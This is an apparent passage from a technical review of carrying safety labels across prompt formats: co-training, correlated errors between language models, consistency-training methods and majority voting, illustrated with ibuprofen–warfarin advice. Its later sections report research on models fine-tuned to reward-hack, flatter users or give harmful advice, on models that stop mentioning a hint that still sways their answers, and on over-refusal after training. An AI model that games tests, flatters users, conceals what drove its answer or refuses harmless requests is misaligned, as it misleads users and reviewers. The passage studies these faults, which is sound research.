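Later theory applied expansion to training with a single view. In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2021) considered a model that learns from pseudo-labels while also learning to answer alike on similar inputs. Their condition concerns the neighbours of an item, meaning the items that small changes can turn into something close to it. For any small set S of items within a class, the neighbourhood must be larger than S by some factor c:

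P(neighbourhood of S) ≥ c · P(S), with c > 1

Training for similar answers can correct a wrongly labelled message if most of its neighbours are labelled correctly. But if the model is wrong about every message that mentions naproxen, the neighbours are wrong too, and the training preserves the mistake. Internal coherence maximization, which selects labels that fit together, has the same weakness.

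*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studies strong models that learn from a weaker model's labels. Its bounds reflect the idea that the strong model can correct the weaker model's mistakes when it cannot reproduce them without making additional errors. This idea applies poorly to two prompts given to one model, because a model that wrongly treats naproxen as safe can repeat that mistake in free text without making additional errors.

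For labels to spread from multiple choice to free text, the model must get some items right in multiple choice that it doesn't yet handle well in free text. Its confident multiple-choice mistakes must also be rare, or the answer key must catch them. Developers can check both conditions on items with an answer key by counting how many the model handles well in both formats, in only one, or in neither. Such a count can show that expansion fails, but it can't prove that it holds for every pair of sets that might arise in training.

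If developers sample one reply per question and filter by agreement, keeping only replies that match the checked answer, they discard the questions that would most improve the model's free-text replies. They can avoid this by sampling several replies per question and keeping any that match, but this works only if the model sometimes gives the right advice.

### Co-training a prompted model

In 2022, Lang and colleagues tested co-training with prompts, taking the two views from different models. In one set-up, GPT-3 answered each item through four prompts, each containing one labelled example. Its output probabilities formed one view, and a small trainable layer rescaled and combined them. The other view was the item's internal representation in DeBERTa, a much smaller language model whose last layers the researchers trained.

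The other set-up used T0-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, instead of GPT-3. The model's weights stayed fixed, and training adjusted a "soft prompt", a block of about 41,000 numbers that the model processes before the question.

In each round, one model labelled the unlabelled items and the other trained on the labels that seemed most reliable. GPT-3's labels counted as reliable if they had a high probability. Labels from DeBERTa and T0 counted as reliable if the item's nearest neighbours in the model's internal representation mostly had the same label. The researchers ran five rounds with fresh labels each time, starting with the most reliable half of the items and adding another 10% each round. The table shows accuracy before and after.

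| Prompted model | Task | Before | After | DeBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | RTE (does a passage imply a statement?) | 62.8% | 64.9% | 67.4% |
| GPT-3 | CB (similar, with three labels) | 76.8% | 83.5% | 86.2% |
| GPT-3 | TREC (what type of answer does a question need?) | 77.2% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| T0-3B | RTE | 68.9% | 87.0% | 86.3% |
| T0-3B | CB | 58.9% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| T0-3B | BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 56.4% | 49.1% | 48.9% |

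For T0 on RTE, co-training without any labels for the task came close to the 90.6% achieved by training the soft prompt on the full labelled dataset.

The method failed on BoolQ because the initial labels were too noisy. Blum and Mitchell's theory requires the labels' two error rates to add up to less than 1, and learning needs more data as the sum approaches 1. The sum was 0.93 after the first round and 0.98 at the start of the next.

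Views that start out different can lose their independence during training, as happened with DeBERTa and T0 on CB. DeBERTa's most reliable labels were 98% accurate after the first step, but T0's soft prompt had only 112 examples to learn from and overfitted them. T0's next labels were worse, DeBERTa learned from them, and the two models ended up making almost identical predictions.

GPT-3 and T0 are now several generations old, and all of these tasks had a fixed list of labels. The experiments also did not test two prompts to one model, because the second view always came from DeBERTa.

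Nigam and Ghani (2000), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness and Applicability of Co-training*, found that text classification algorithms using a natural, independent split of a text's features did better than algorithms that ignored the split. Where no natural split existed, an artificial one could still help. Rewording a prompt resembles an artificial split, but it gives the model the same information twice instead of dividing it.

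A more recent experiment also suggests that differences between language models help. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, in 12 pairings across 15 tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%. They gained more on tasks where the two models' mistakes were less alike (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain). Differences in accuracy explained much of that pattern, and controlling for them reduced the correlation to −0.35.

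### How far different models share mistakes

Different companies' models make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared multiple-choice answers on two public leaderboards. On HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company overlapped more, as did more accurate models, even from different companies.

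Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each picked according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the same chance for two independent models that are equally accurate. A κ of zero means that the models agree no more than independent ones would. More capable models had higher κ. When models graded free-text answers without an answer key, they gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

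Ding's small comparison with newer models gave similar results. On the questions that both gpt-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 71% of the time, compared with 38% expected by chance. With Claude Opus 4.7 the figures were 50% and 27%, but on only 12 questions, too few to rule out chance.

These figures describe which wrong answer the models chose. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so what matters there is how often both models are wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this kind of overlap for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence implied, contradicted or was neutral about another. Kohli converted the average correlation between their errors, ρ, into a number of independent votes:

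Effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With an error correlation of ρ = 0.391, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Rewording the prompt didn't change the number of effective votes, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9. These tests compared errors across models, so they don't show how much one model's errors change when its prompt changes.

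Under the same formula, repeated sampling adds little. *Multi-agent Scaling* reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 among repeated answers from one model, so ten answers are equivalent to between 1.0 and 1.7 independent votes.

### Building a less dependent second view

Choosing a model from another family is the easiest change, but it may achieve little. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models judge the same claims. They read each model's verdict with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families than for pairs from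 the same family.

Two models can be wrong together by chance as well as through correlation. If a more unusual model is also less accurate, the extra chance errors can cancel the benefit of lower correlation. Developers should therefore compare candidate models on items with an answer key and choose the one that leaves the fewest joint errors. Selecting for measured differences can help. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of models chosen this way gave fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks, with reductions of 0.2 to 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions.

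Using probes to read a model's activations, instead of relying on its written answers, does not make errors independent either. Gorbett and colleagues found that probes reduced joint acceptance of false claims from 13.3% to 9.1% because they were more accurate, but the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers.

Asking models about both a claim and its opposite can reveal some shared errors without labels. If two models both accept "naproxen is safe with warfarin" and "naproxen is not safe with warfarin", both are wrong about one of them. This test misses errors where both models accept only the false claim. On three of Gorbett and colleagues' datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but contradictions could prove only 2% to 11% false.

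Developers could reduce shared errors by retrieving a page of drug guidance for the model when it answers the yes/no question but not when it writes to the patient. A gap in what the model learned in training would then affect mainly the free text, and disagreement between the two answers would expose it. This works only if the page covers the drug. If the page names ibuprofen but not naproxen, the model must still rely on its training to answer about naproxen. Giving the model the same page for both formats might improve both answers, but they would then share any mistake in the page.

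Looking up a reply's drugs in a database depends even less on the model. The lookup's errors come from drug names it fails to extract and interactions missing from the database, which have little to do with how a model phrases advice. Some errors could still be shared, because databases such as the one behind *RxSafeBench* draw on medical websites that models may also have learned from. A lookup is probably the best second check for named drugs and doses, and it takes little enough computation to run on every reply, but it cannot show whether the advice suits the patient.

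People are better placed to judge that, and their errors seem less correlated than models' errors. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. Kohli treated the annotators as interchangeable, and the same pool also determined the correct answers, which may inflate the human figure. Khan and colleagues found that pharmacists can also disagree about free-text advice.

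Since experts can't read every reply, they should spend part of their time checking randomly chosen pairs in which the model's two answers agree. If a pharmacist finds that both answers give the same dangerous advice in 10 of 200 such pairs, developers can estimate that about 5% of agreeing pairs contain a shared error.

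## Training a model to answer alike across prompts

When a model's yes/no answer conflicts with its free-text advice, developers can discard the pair or use consistency training to make the two agree. This training usually makes answers more alike, at least on prompts similar to the training prompts. Whether the shared answer is safe depends on which answer was the target and how well the model behaved before training.

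### From altered images to reworded questions

The idea became popular in image classification. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after someone shifts it by a few pixels, so a classifier should label both versions alike even if nobody has labelled the photograph. Consistency regularization adds this requirement to the training loss:

Total loss = loss on labelled examples + λ · average of d( f(x), f(x′) )

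Here f(x) is the model's prediction for an unlabelled example x, x′ is an altered copy of x, d measures how far apart the two predictions are, and λ sets the weight given to agreement.

Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, described a simple version, the Π-model. It processes each image twice with different random alterations and penalises the squared difference between the two predictions. Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (UDA), applied the idea to text as well, for example by translating a sentence into another language and back. UDA treats the prediction for the original as a fixed target and trains the model to match it on the altered copy. *FixMatch*, by Sohn and colleagues (2020), uses the model's prediction for a lightly altered image as a pseudo-label, keeps it only if the model gives it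 a high probability, and trains the model to predict the same label for a heavily altered copy.

For language models, the altered copy can be another wording of the prompt. In *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2022) worded each unlabelled question in several ways and trained the model to bring its answer to each wording closer to its answer to another. When they combined T0-3B's answers across wordings, this method, called swarm distillation, raised its accuracy on 9 of 11 datasets, including a gain of about 10 points on RTE.

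Later results for swarm distillation were less favourable. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which it made answers more consistent but less accurate. In the paper's own tests on 11 datasets, swarm distillation left agreement almost unchanged and raised F1, a measure of accuracy, by 1.4%. The paper's alternative method trains the model to answer every wording of a prompt the way it already answers most of them. This raised agreement by 11.6% and F1 by 8.9%.

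A model that learns to answer consistently across its training prompts may not do so on other tasks. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) compared several training methods on four models and found that the gains from a consistency loss did not transfer from the training tasks to the test tasks. Developers who want a model to be consistent about drug safety should therefore test it on drugs and kinds of patient that were not in the training prompts.

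### How a consistency loss can fail

A model that called every drug combination unsafe would have a consistency loss of zero, just as a constant answer passes the simplest form of Li and colleagues' test. Labelled examples normally prevent this, because a constant answer does badly on them.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) encountered collapse in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They rewarded a small model, Gemma-2-2B, for choosing an option equally often with and without a hint in the prompt. In early runs, the model settled on the same answer for every question at every learning rate (the size of the training steps) they had tried by then. Even the version they reported answered D to 54% of questions that contained no hint. A model that always answers D appears to resist every hint in favour of A, B or C, so a collapsed model can score well on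 a test of resistance.

Another failure is confirmation bias, where the model reinforces its own mistakes, as can also happen in self-training. *FixMatch* reduces this by dropping uncertain pseudo-labels, but that helps only if confident predictions are usually right, and in Ding's study they were often wrong.

The loss also assumes that altering a prompt leaves the right answer unchanged. Adding "my doctor has approved ibuprofen for me" to a patient's message breaks this assumption, because the NHS advice allows for such approval. A pair of training prompts published by Africa and Mani has a similar problem. In the original prompt, a user asks what to do with a small emergency fund. The altered version adds that the user is willing to take significant risks for potentially higher returns. Training the model to answer both alike teaches it to ignore a preference that could reasonably affect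 financial advice.

### Which answer moves

Suppose a model advises against ibuprofen with probability p = 0.6 when it answers a yes/no question and with probability q = 0.1 when it replies to a patient. The answer key says that advising against it is correct. A symmetric loss penalises the gap and ignores the key:

L = (p − q)²

The slope of this loss is 2(p − q) = 1 for p and −1 for q, so each training step lowers p by as much as it raises q. A step of size 0.1 changes the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.2, and further steps bring both to their average, 0.35. The model then usually gets the yes/no question wrong, though before training it was right more often than not.

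A one-way loss treats one side as a constant, c, and moves only the other:

L = (q − c)²

The table shows where each choice of target would lead if training fully succeeded.

| Target | Yes/no: probability of "avoid" | Free text: probability of "avoid" | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Average of the two | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Free-text probability | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
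| Yes/no probability | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Correct answer from the key, for free text only | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Three of the trained versions reach perfect agreement, including one that recommends ibuprofen 90% of the time in both formats. The version with the safest free text has a gap of 0.40 between formats, so developers who judged the training by agreement alone would rank it last.

Hejabi and colleagues show that swarm distillation pulls a model's answers to all wordings of a prompt towards their average. They suggest that accuracy falls because this average includes lower-quality answers.

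The example assumes that training can move the two probabilities separately. In a real model, the same weights produce both answers, so training the free-text answer can also change the yes/no answer. Developers can keep the targets fixed by taking them from a frozen copy of the original model, but they still need to ask the yes/no questions again after training.

### What the model has to match

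Several one-way methods for reducing sycophancy pair a clean question with an altered version that contains a misleading hint, such as "I think the answer is B". The model's response to the clean question is the target, and the methods differ in which part of that response they use.

| Method | Taken from the clean prompt | Trained on the altered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-augmented | The original model's full reply | The probability of that reply |
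| Activation | The original model's internal activations | The activations |
| Rate-matching | How often a behaviour occurs | How often the same behaviour occurs |
| On-policy | A frozen copy's probability for each token | The replies the model now writes |

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced bias-augmented consistency training. The original model writes a reply, y, to the clean prompt, and developers fine-tune the model to give that reply to the altered prompt, x′:

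L = −log P(y | x′)

The target is a complete reply to a prompt with no hint, so it never mentions the hint, and training on it discourages the model from doing so. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that after bias-augmented training, two models mentioned the hint less often even on questions where it still changed their answer. For example, a model might recommend ibuprofen because the patient said they had always taken it, but leave that out of its reasoning, making the hint's influence harder for a reviewer to notice.

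Activation consistency training compares the numbers inside the model instead of the text it writes. If h is the set of activations for one token at one layer, the loss is the average of:

‖ h(altered prompt) − h(clean prompt) ‖²

The average covers the layers and the tokens that both prompts share at the end. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. Bias-augmented training protected better against adversarial prompts, while activation training had almost no effect on refusals of harmless requests.

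Other parts of the model can serve as targets too. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) matched attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Across five models, this gave the best results on types of misleading hint that were not in the training data. When the problem was that a model's replies became distressed after repeated rejection, matching attention or activations made the model worse, while bias-augmented training almost eliminated the distressed replies. The best part of the model to match therefore seems to depend on the problem being corrected.

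Imran and colleagues designed rate-matching to constrain only the behaviour of interest. They sample many replies to each prompt and use a program to mark whether each reply shows the behaviour (T = 1) or not (T = 0). Let p be the behaviour's rate on the altered prompt and p₀ its rate on the clean one. Each reply to the altered prompt then earns this reward:

r = −(p − p₀)(T − p)

Suppose a model recommends ibuprofen in 40% of replies when the patient says they have always taken it, and in 5% when the patient doesn't say this. A reply that recommends ibuprofen gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and any other reply gets −0.35 × (−0.40) = +0.14. Training on these rewards makes the recommendation less common, and the rewards shrink to zero as the recommendation rate approaches 5%. The rewards don't depend on anything else in the reply, so the model can still mention the patient's habit.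 With more than two prompts, developers can also use the lowest rate as the target.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B on one type of hint, an argument for a wrong option, and tested them on that type and five others. Rate-matching reduced the influence of the trained type less than bias-augmented training did. On the other five types, it did equally well with Llama and better with GPT-OSS. Rate-matching did not significantly reduce how often the models mentioned any of those five types, although GPT-OSS mentioned the trained type less often after rate-matching. Rate-matching needed 64 questions, compared with 2,048 for bias-augmented training, but it sampled 256 replies for each.

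These differences matter for carrying safety labels because the two prompts need different kinds of answer. Bias-augmented training can't use "no" as the full reply to a patient with back pain. Activation training needs the prompts to end in the same tokens, which a multiple-choice question and a patient's message usually don't. Rate-matching needs only a matching rule that can sort both outputs. Imran and colleagues suggest using it to make a model consistent across answer formats, but they tested it only on multiple-choice questions with and without hints. Mistakes in the matching rule would also affect what rate-matching trains the model to do.

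### Training on the model's current replies

Bias-augmented training uses replies that the model wrote before training began. As the model changes, it may write quite different replies, which this training doesn't correct. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* by training on the replies that the model writes at each step.

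Their method starts with two identical copies of a model, a "student" that will change and a "teacher" that stays frozen. The student writes a reply to the altered prompt, x′. The teacher does not write anything. It calculates how probable each token of the student's reply would be after the clean prompt, x. For each token y_t, the training signal is:

δ_t = log P_student(y_t | earlier tokens, x′) − log P_teacher(y_t | earlier tokens, x)

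Training lowers the average of δ over the student's own replies, which makes tokens with a high δ less likely. Suppose the student has written "You could take" to a patient who says they have always used ibuprofen. If the student gives "ibuprofen" a probability of 0.50 as the next token and the teacher gives it 0.05, then δ = log 10, or about 2.3, and training makes that token less likely. If the student gives "paracetamol" 0.30 and the teacher gives it 0.90, δ is about −1.1 and training makes it more likely.

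The researchers tested this on three models with 6,000 pairs of multiple-choice questions. Before training, the models chose the wrong answer the user suggested 15.4% of the time on average. Bias-augmented training lowered this rate to 11.2%, and on-policy training lowered it to 8.1%. On-policy training barely changed accuracy on questions without a hint.

On-policy training also harmed other abilities less. gpt-oss-20b lost 15 to 35 points on three general benchmarks after bias-augmented training against sycophancy, but stayed within about 7 points of its original scores after on-policy training.

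Both methods protected models well against a fixed set of adversarial prompts. On-policy training did better overall against an attacker that adapted to each trained model, but the paper gives conflicting figures for how much better.

Another experiment by Han and colleagues comes closer to carrying a checked label. They took 104 safety facts from authoritative sources, such as advice not to give uncut cherry tomatoes to children under two. The teacher's prompt stated the relevant fact and asked for a reply that included it. The student's prompt contained only the user's question, such as a request for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old. Training encouraged the student to mention the danger without being asked.

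On-policy training beat fine-tuning on fixed replies for two of the three models, and matched it for the third, when they were tested on facts from subjects that training had not covered. But on-policy training lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on harmless questions from 0.89 to 0.81, because the model refused too often on a few topics.

Developers could use the same set-up for warfarin by giving the teacher the checked answer, that ibuprofen is unsafe with warfarin, and giving the student only the patient's message. The target would be a complete free-text reply informed by the checked answer, so nobody would have to write one from the "no" label. But the student would also learn from the unchecked parts of the teacher's reply, such as the substitute it suggests for ibuprofen. The method also adds no knowledge, and Han and colleagues note that it works poorly if no prompt makes the teacher behave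 well.

### Useful hints lose influence too

A misleading hint should not change a model's answer, but some hints are correct. If a patient writes "my doctor says ibuprofen is fine for me", a good reply takes that into account. Most tests of consistency training use only wrong hints, so a model that ignores every hint gets a perfect score.

In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues tested whether trained models could tell the difference. They applied bias-augmented, activation, attention and rate-matching training to Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. About 20% of the training hints named the correct option. The models answered with a single letter.

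The clearest comparison used questions that a model got wrong without a hint. The researchers added a hint that pointed either to the correct option or to a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less often. The drop was about the same for each kind, ranging from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger for correct hints than for wrong ones.

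This result follows from the training objective, because a model can satisfy all of these losses by ignoring the hint. Even when the hint is correct, the target is the model's own answer without it, which is often wrong. For Gemma, the target differed from the hint on 144 of the 239 training questions where the hint was correct.

The researchers then used the answer key to choose better targets for bias-augmented training. They kept targets that were right, corrected wrong targets when the hint was right, and dropped the other questions. The models stayed more responsive to correct hints but resisted wrong hints less. Training on correct targets may therefore not teach a model when to trust a user. Gupta and colleagues point to more promising results from reinforcement learning in which the hints were right half the time and the model earned rewards for correct answers.

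Every hint in training came before the question, and most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers moved the hints after the answer options. Among hints of similar initial strength, activation training removed 82% of Llama's hint-following when the hint came before the options but only 17% when it came after them. When the hint came at the end of the prompt, bias-augmented training made Llama follow wrong hints more often than it had originally. Rate-matching on Llama was the main exception, losing only about 23 points of its effect when the hint moved from the front to just after the options.

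Varying the position of the hints in training made bias-augmented training work for both models when the hint came at the end of the prompt, but halved its effect on Llama when the hint came at the front. Patients can mention a habit or a doctor's advice anywhere in a message, so developers need to vary the position in their tests too.

Gupta and colleagues also examined a few attention heads, small components through which hints affect these models' answers. Resetting these heads to their values without a hint corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that hints still caused after training. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Training seems to have reduced the influence of hints through these heads without eliminating it.

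These experiments used two small models and single-letter answers, and some analyses used only one training run. They do not show how larger models that write free text would respond, but they show why a test of consistency training should include correct hints and new positions.

### When the model already misbehaves

Consistency training is riskier when the model has a stable fault to begin with. For a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Africa and Mani deliberately gave 108 models such faults. They started with seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and fine-tuned them to show one of four kinds of misbehaviour:

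- **Reward hacking:** exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that works only on the known test cases. The average rate before consistency training was 76%.
- **Emergent misalignment:** harmful behaviour on many subjects after training on bad examples in one, here risky financial advice (18%).
- **Spurious correlation:** relying on an irrelevant pattern, here predicting that a restaurant review is positive if it mentions ambience (40%).
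- **Sycophancy:** confirming a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors (78%).

They then applied seven consistency methods. Five produced pseudo-labels for new prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned the faulty model on those labels. The other two were activation and bias-augmented training. As a control, the researchers used greedy self-training, which fine-tunes a model on one reply per prompt without comparing or filtering replies. The table gives the average change in the rate of misbehaviour, in percentage points, for models of up to 20 billion parameters.

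| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the most probable of three replies | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Generate three replies in different ways; another model picks one | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Keep replies that agree across answer formats | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Have the model revise its reply | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
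| Have the model score its reply | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| Activation training | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| Bias-augmented training | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| Control: greedy self-training | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

Across all seven methods and model sizes, misbehaviour fell in 63% of the reward-hacking runs, 72% of the emergent-misalignment runs and 50% of the spurious-correlation runs, but only 25% of the sycophancy runs. The paper gives the total as 602 runs, but its counts for the four behaviours add up to 682. The total seems to omit the 80 activation and bias-augmented runs.

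Individual runs varied widely, so many of the averages are uncertain. Activation and bias-augmented training both consistently reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, in at least 19 of 20 runs for each combination of method and behavior. Activation training lowered sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs. Bias-augmented training lowered it in 7 of 20, which could be due to chance.

Some of the largest improvements may come from damage to the models, since a model that can no longer answer exam questions may also be unable to exploit a test. Average accuracy on MMLU was 28% after activation training and 26% after bias-augmented training, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It was at least 52% after each of the five pseudo-label methods. The true loss is hard to determine because the paper's averages by method are inconsistent with its averages by model.

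The models complied more with harmful requests after consistency training, so it did not make them safer in general either. Their average score on StrongREJECT, which measures this compliance, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. One passage in the paper's appendix treats this rise as an improvement, but a higher score means more compliance.

### What an agreement filter selects

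Filtering by agreement across formats is the closest method to carrying labels without an answer key. The model answers each prompt three ways: normally, with step-by-step reasoning, and in JSON, a structured data format. GPT-4o-mini judges whether the answers mean the same thing. The normal answer becomes training data if it matches at least one of the others.

This filter lowered sycophancy in only 6 of 27 runs. Africa and Mani compared it with greedy self-training on the same models and found that sycophancy was 7.2 points higher with the filter (p = 0.042). The evidence is moderate, because this was one of several comparisons and the others were not significant. The filter did no better than the control on reward hacking.

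A filter can make the training data worse than the model that produced it. Let m be the share of replies that misbehave, a the share of those that pass the filter, and b the share of good replies that pass. The share of misbehaving replies in the training data is then:

m·a / ( m·a + (1 − m)·b )

This exceeds m whenever a is greater than b. Suppose 60 of 100 replies confirm a user's mistake and 40 correct it. The confirmations are nearly identical in every format, so 90% pass the filter. The corrections require arithmetic, which the model sometimes gets wrong, so only 60% pass. The filter keeps 54 confirmations and 24 corrections, which raises the share of sycophantic replies from 60% to 69%. With an answer key, developers could remove all 54 confirmations.

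Africa and Mani prove a similar result for methods that generate several replies and keep the one with the highest score. These methods increase misbehaviour if higher-scoring replies misbehave more often, and reduce it if they misbehave less often. In most of their experiments, however, the score had little relation to misbehaviour, and generating one reply and keeping it often worked as well as choosing among several. For one Llama model, having the model score its replies cut reward hacking by 22 points with one candidate but did not reduce it with eight.

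They therefore attribute much of the fall in reward hacking and emergent misalignment to fine-tuning on the model's own replies, whether or not those replies are filtered. Greedy self-training, the control, lowered reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, which supports this explanation. It left the average rate of sycophancy almost unchanged, which suggests that selecting or revising replies contributed to the increase in sycophancy under the other methods. However, the control always used the model's most probable wording, while several of the other methods sampled at random, and this difference may explain part of the result.

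Gupta's experiments also included a control that fine-tuned each model on its own answers without hints. On Gemma, the control reduced hint-following two thirds as much as bias-augmented training did for the type of hint used in that training. On Llama, it increased hint-following. Without such a control, developers could attribute an improvement to training the model to answer alike across prompts when any fine-tuning on the same answers would have produced it.

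### Why stable faults survive

Africa and Mani argue that consistency training removes faults that vary from prompt to prompt and strengthens those that stay the same. Reward hacking varies because each task has its own loophole, while sycophantic replies follow a fixed pattern of agreement and praise. They found that the replies of an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model differed about ten times more for reward hacking than for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models, while the theory concerns one model's replies to different prompts.

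The results for 70-billion-parameter models suggest that the stability of reward hacking can change with scale. The five pseudo-label methods increased reward hacking in all ten runs at that size, by an average of 23 points. The researchers suggest that larger models exploit tests more coherently, so their reward hacking is no longer fragile. They ran each combination of model and method only once, but the result is a reason not to assume that methods safe for small models are safe for large ones.

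Consistency training reduced sycophancy in earlier studies because those studies started with better-behaved models. Under a one-way loss, a perfectly trained model misbehaves on the altered prompt as often as the original model did on the clean prompt. If a model gives bad advice in 40% of replies when a patient pushes for it and in 5% otherwise, training can lower the 40% to 5%. If it gives bad advice in 80% of replies either way, there is no difference for training to reduce.

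Africa and Mani say this is why their results differ from those of Irpan and colleagues, whose models usually gave good answers to clean prompts. Africa and Mani's comparison of two versions of Llama supports this explanation. The pseudo-label methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the version without instruction training, but lowered it by only 0.2 points in the version already trained with human feedback.

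The explanation fits bias-augmented training less well. In the paper's example, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 without suggesting an answer, so a reply to it cannot flatter the user. It is unclear why training towards such replies increased sycophancy on average. One possible cause is damage to the models' arithmetic.

Before training, developers can look for stable faults by checking a sample of the answers to clean prompts against an answer key. Where no key exists, they can ask a pharmacist to read some of the answers.

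## Using a model's agreement with itself as the label

Some methods use no answer key. They ask a model the same question many times, or many related questions, and treat the answers that fit together best as correct. On several benchmarks, labels made this way have worked nearly as well as true ones. These methods depend on the model's most consistent answers usually being right. When such an answer is wrong, they label it as correct, and training on that label can make the model repeat the mistake almost every time.

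### Taking a majority vote

Language models choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can produce different reasoning and different answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used this variation to improve accuracy. Their method, self-consistency, asks a model to reason step by step, samples m replies, extracts the final answer aᵢ from each, and returns the most common one:

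Chosen answer = the a with the largest Σ [aᵢ = a]

Voting over 40 replies per question raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4% on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need several steps of reasoning. Weighting each vote by the probability of its reasoning made almost no difference, because the model gave right and wrong solutions similar probabilities. Voting therefore helped identify right answers in a way that the probability of a single reply did not.

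Whether voting helps depends on p, the chance that one sampled reply gives the right answer. For a yes/no question and an odd number of replies, n, the chance that the majority is right is:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n replies are right.

| Replies sampled | Majority right if p = 60% | Majority right if p = 40% |
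|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The formula assumes independent replies. Separate samples from one model on one prompt meet this assumption, because each is a fresh draw with the same p. But p differs from question to question, and voting cannot change which answer a model favours. Suppose p is 80% on 70 of 100 questions and 20% on the other 30, so that a single reply is right 62% of the time on average. If p were 62% on every question, enough votes would bring accuracy close to 100%, but for this model they bring it only to about 70%. On the other 30 questions, about 80% of the replies are wrong, so with enough votes the majority answer is almost always wrong.

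Voting tolerates more errors when a question has many possible wrong answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the correct answer can win the vote even if a model gives it only 30% of the time, provided its wrong answers are scattered. A yes/no question about ibuprofen and warfarin has only one wrong answer, so every error counts toward it. The guide also states that accuracy always rises with more samples, but the right-hand column of the table contradicts this.

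### Voting on free text

If a model writes ten replies to a patient with back pain, no two will be identical, so each gets one vote. Wang and colleagues noted that their method needs a fixed set of answers, but suggested extending it to free text with a measure of whether two replies agree or contradict each other.

In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) put all the sampled replies into one prompt and asked the model to select the most consistent one. In one example, each reply to a question gives a different list of names, and the model picks the list whose names appear most often in the others.

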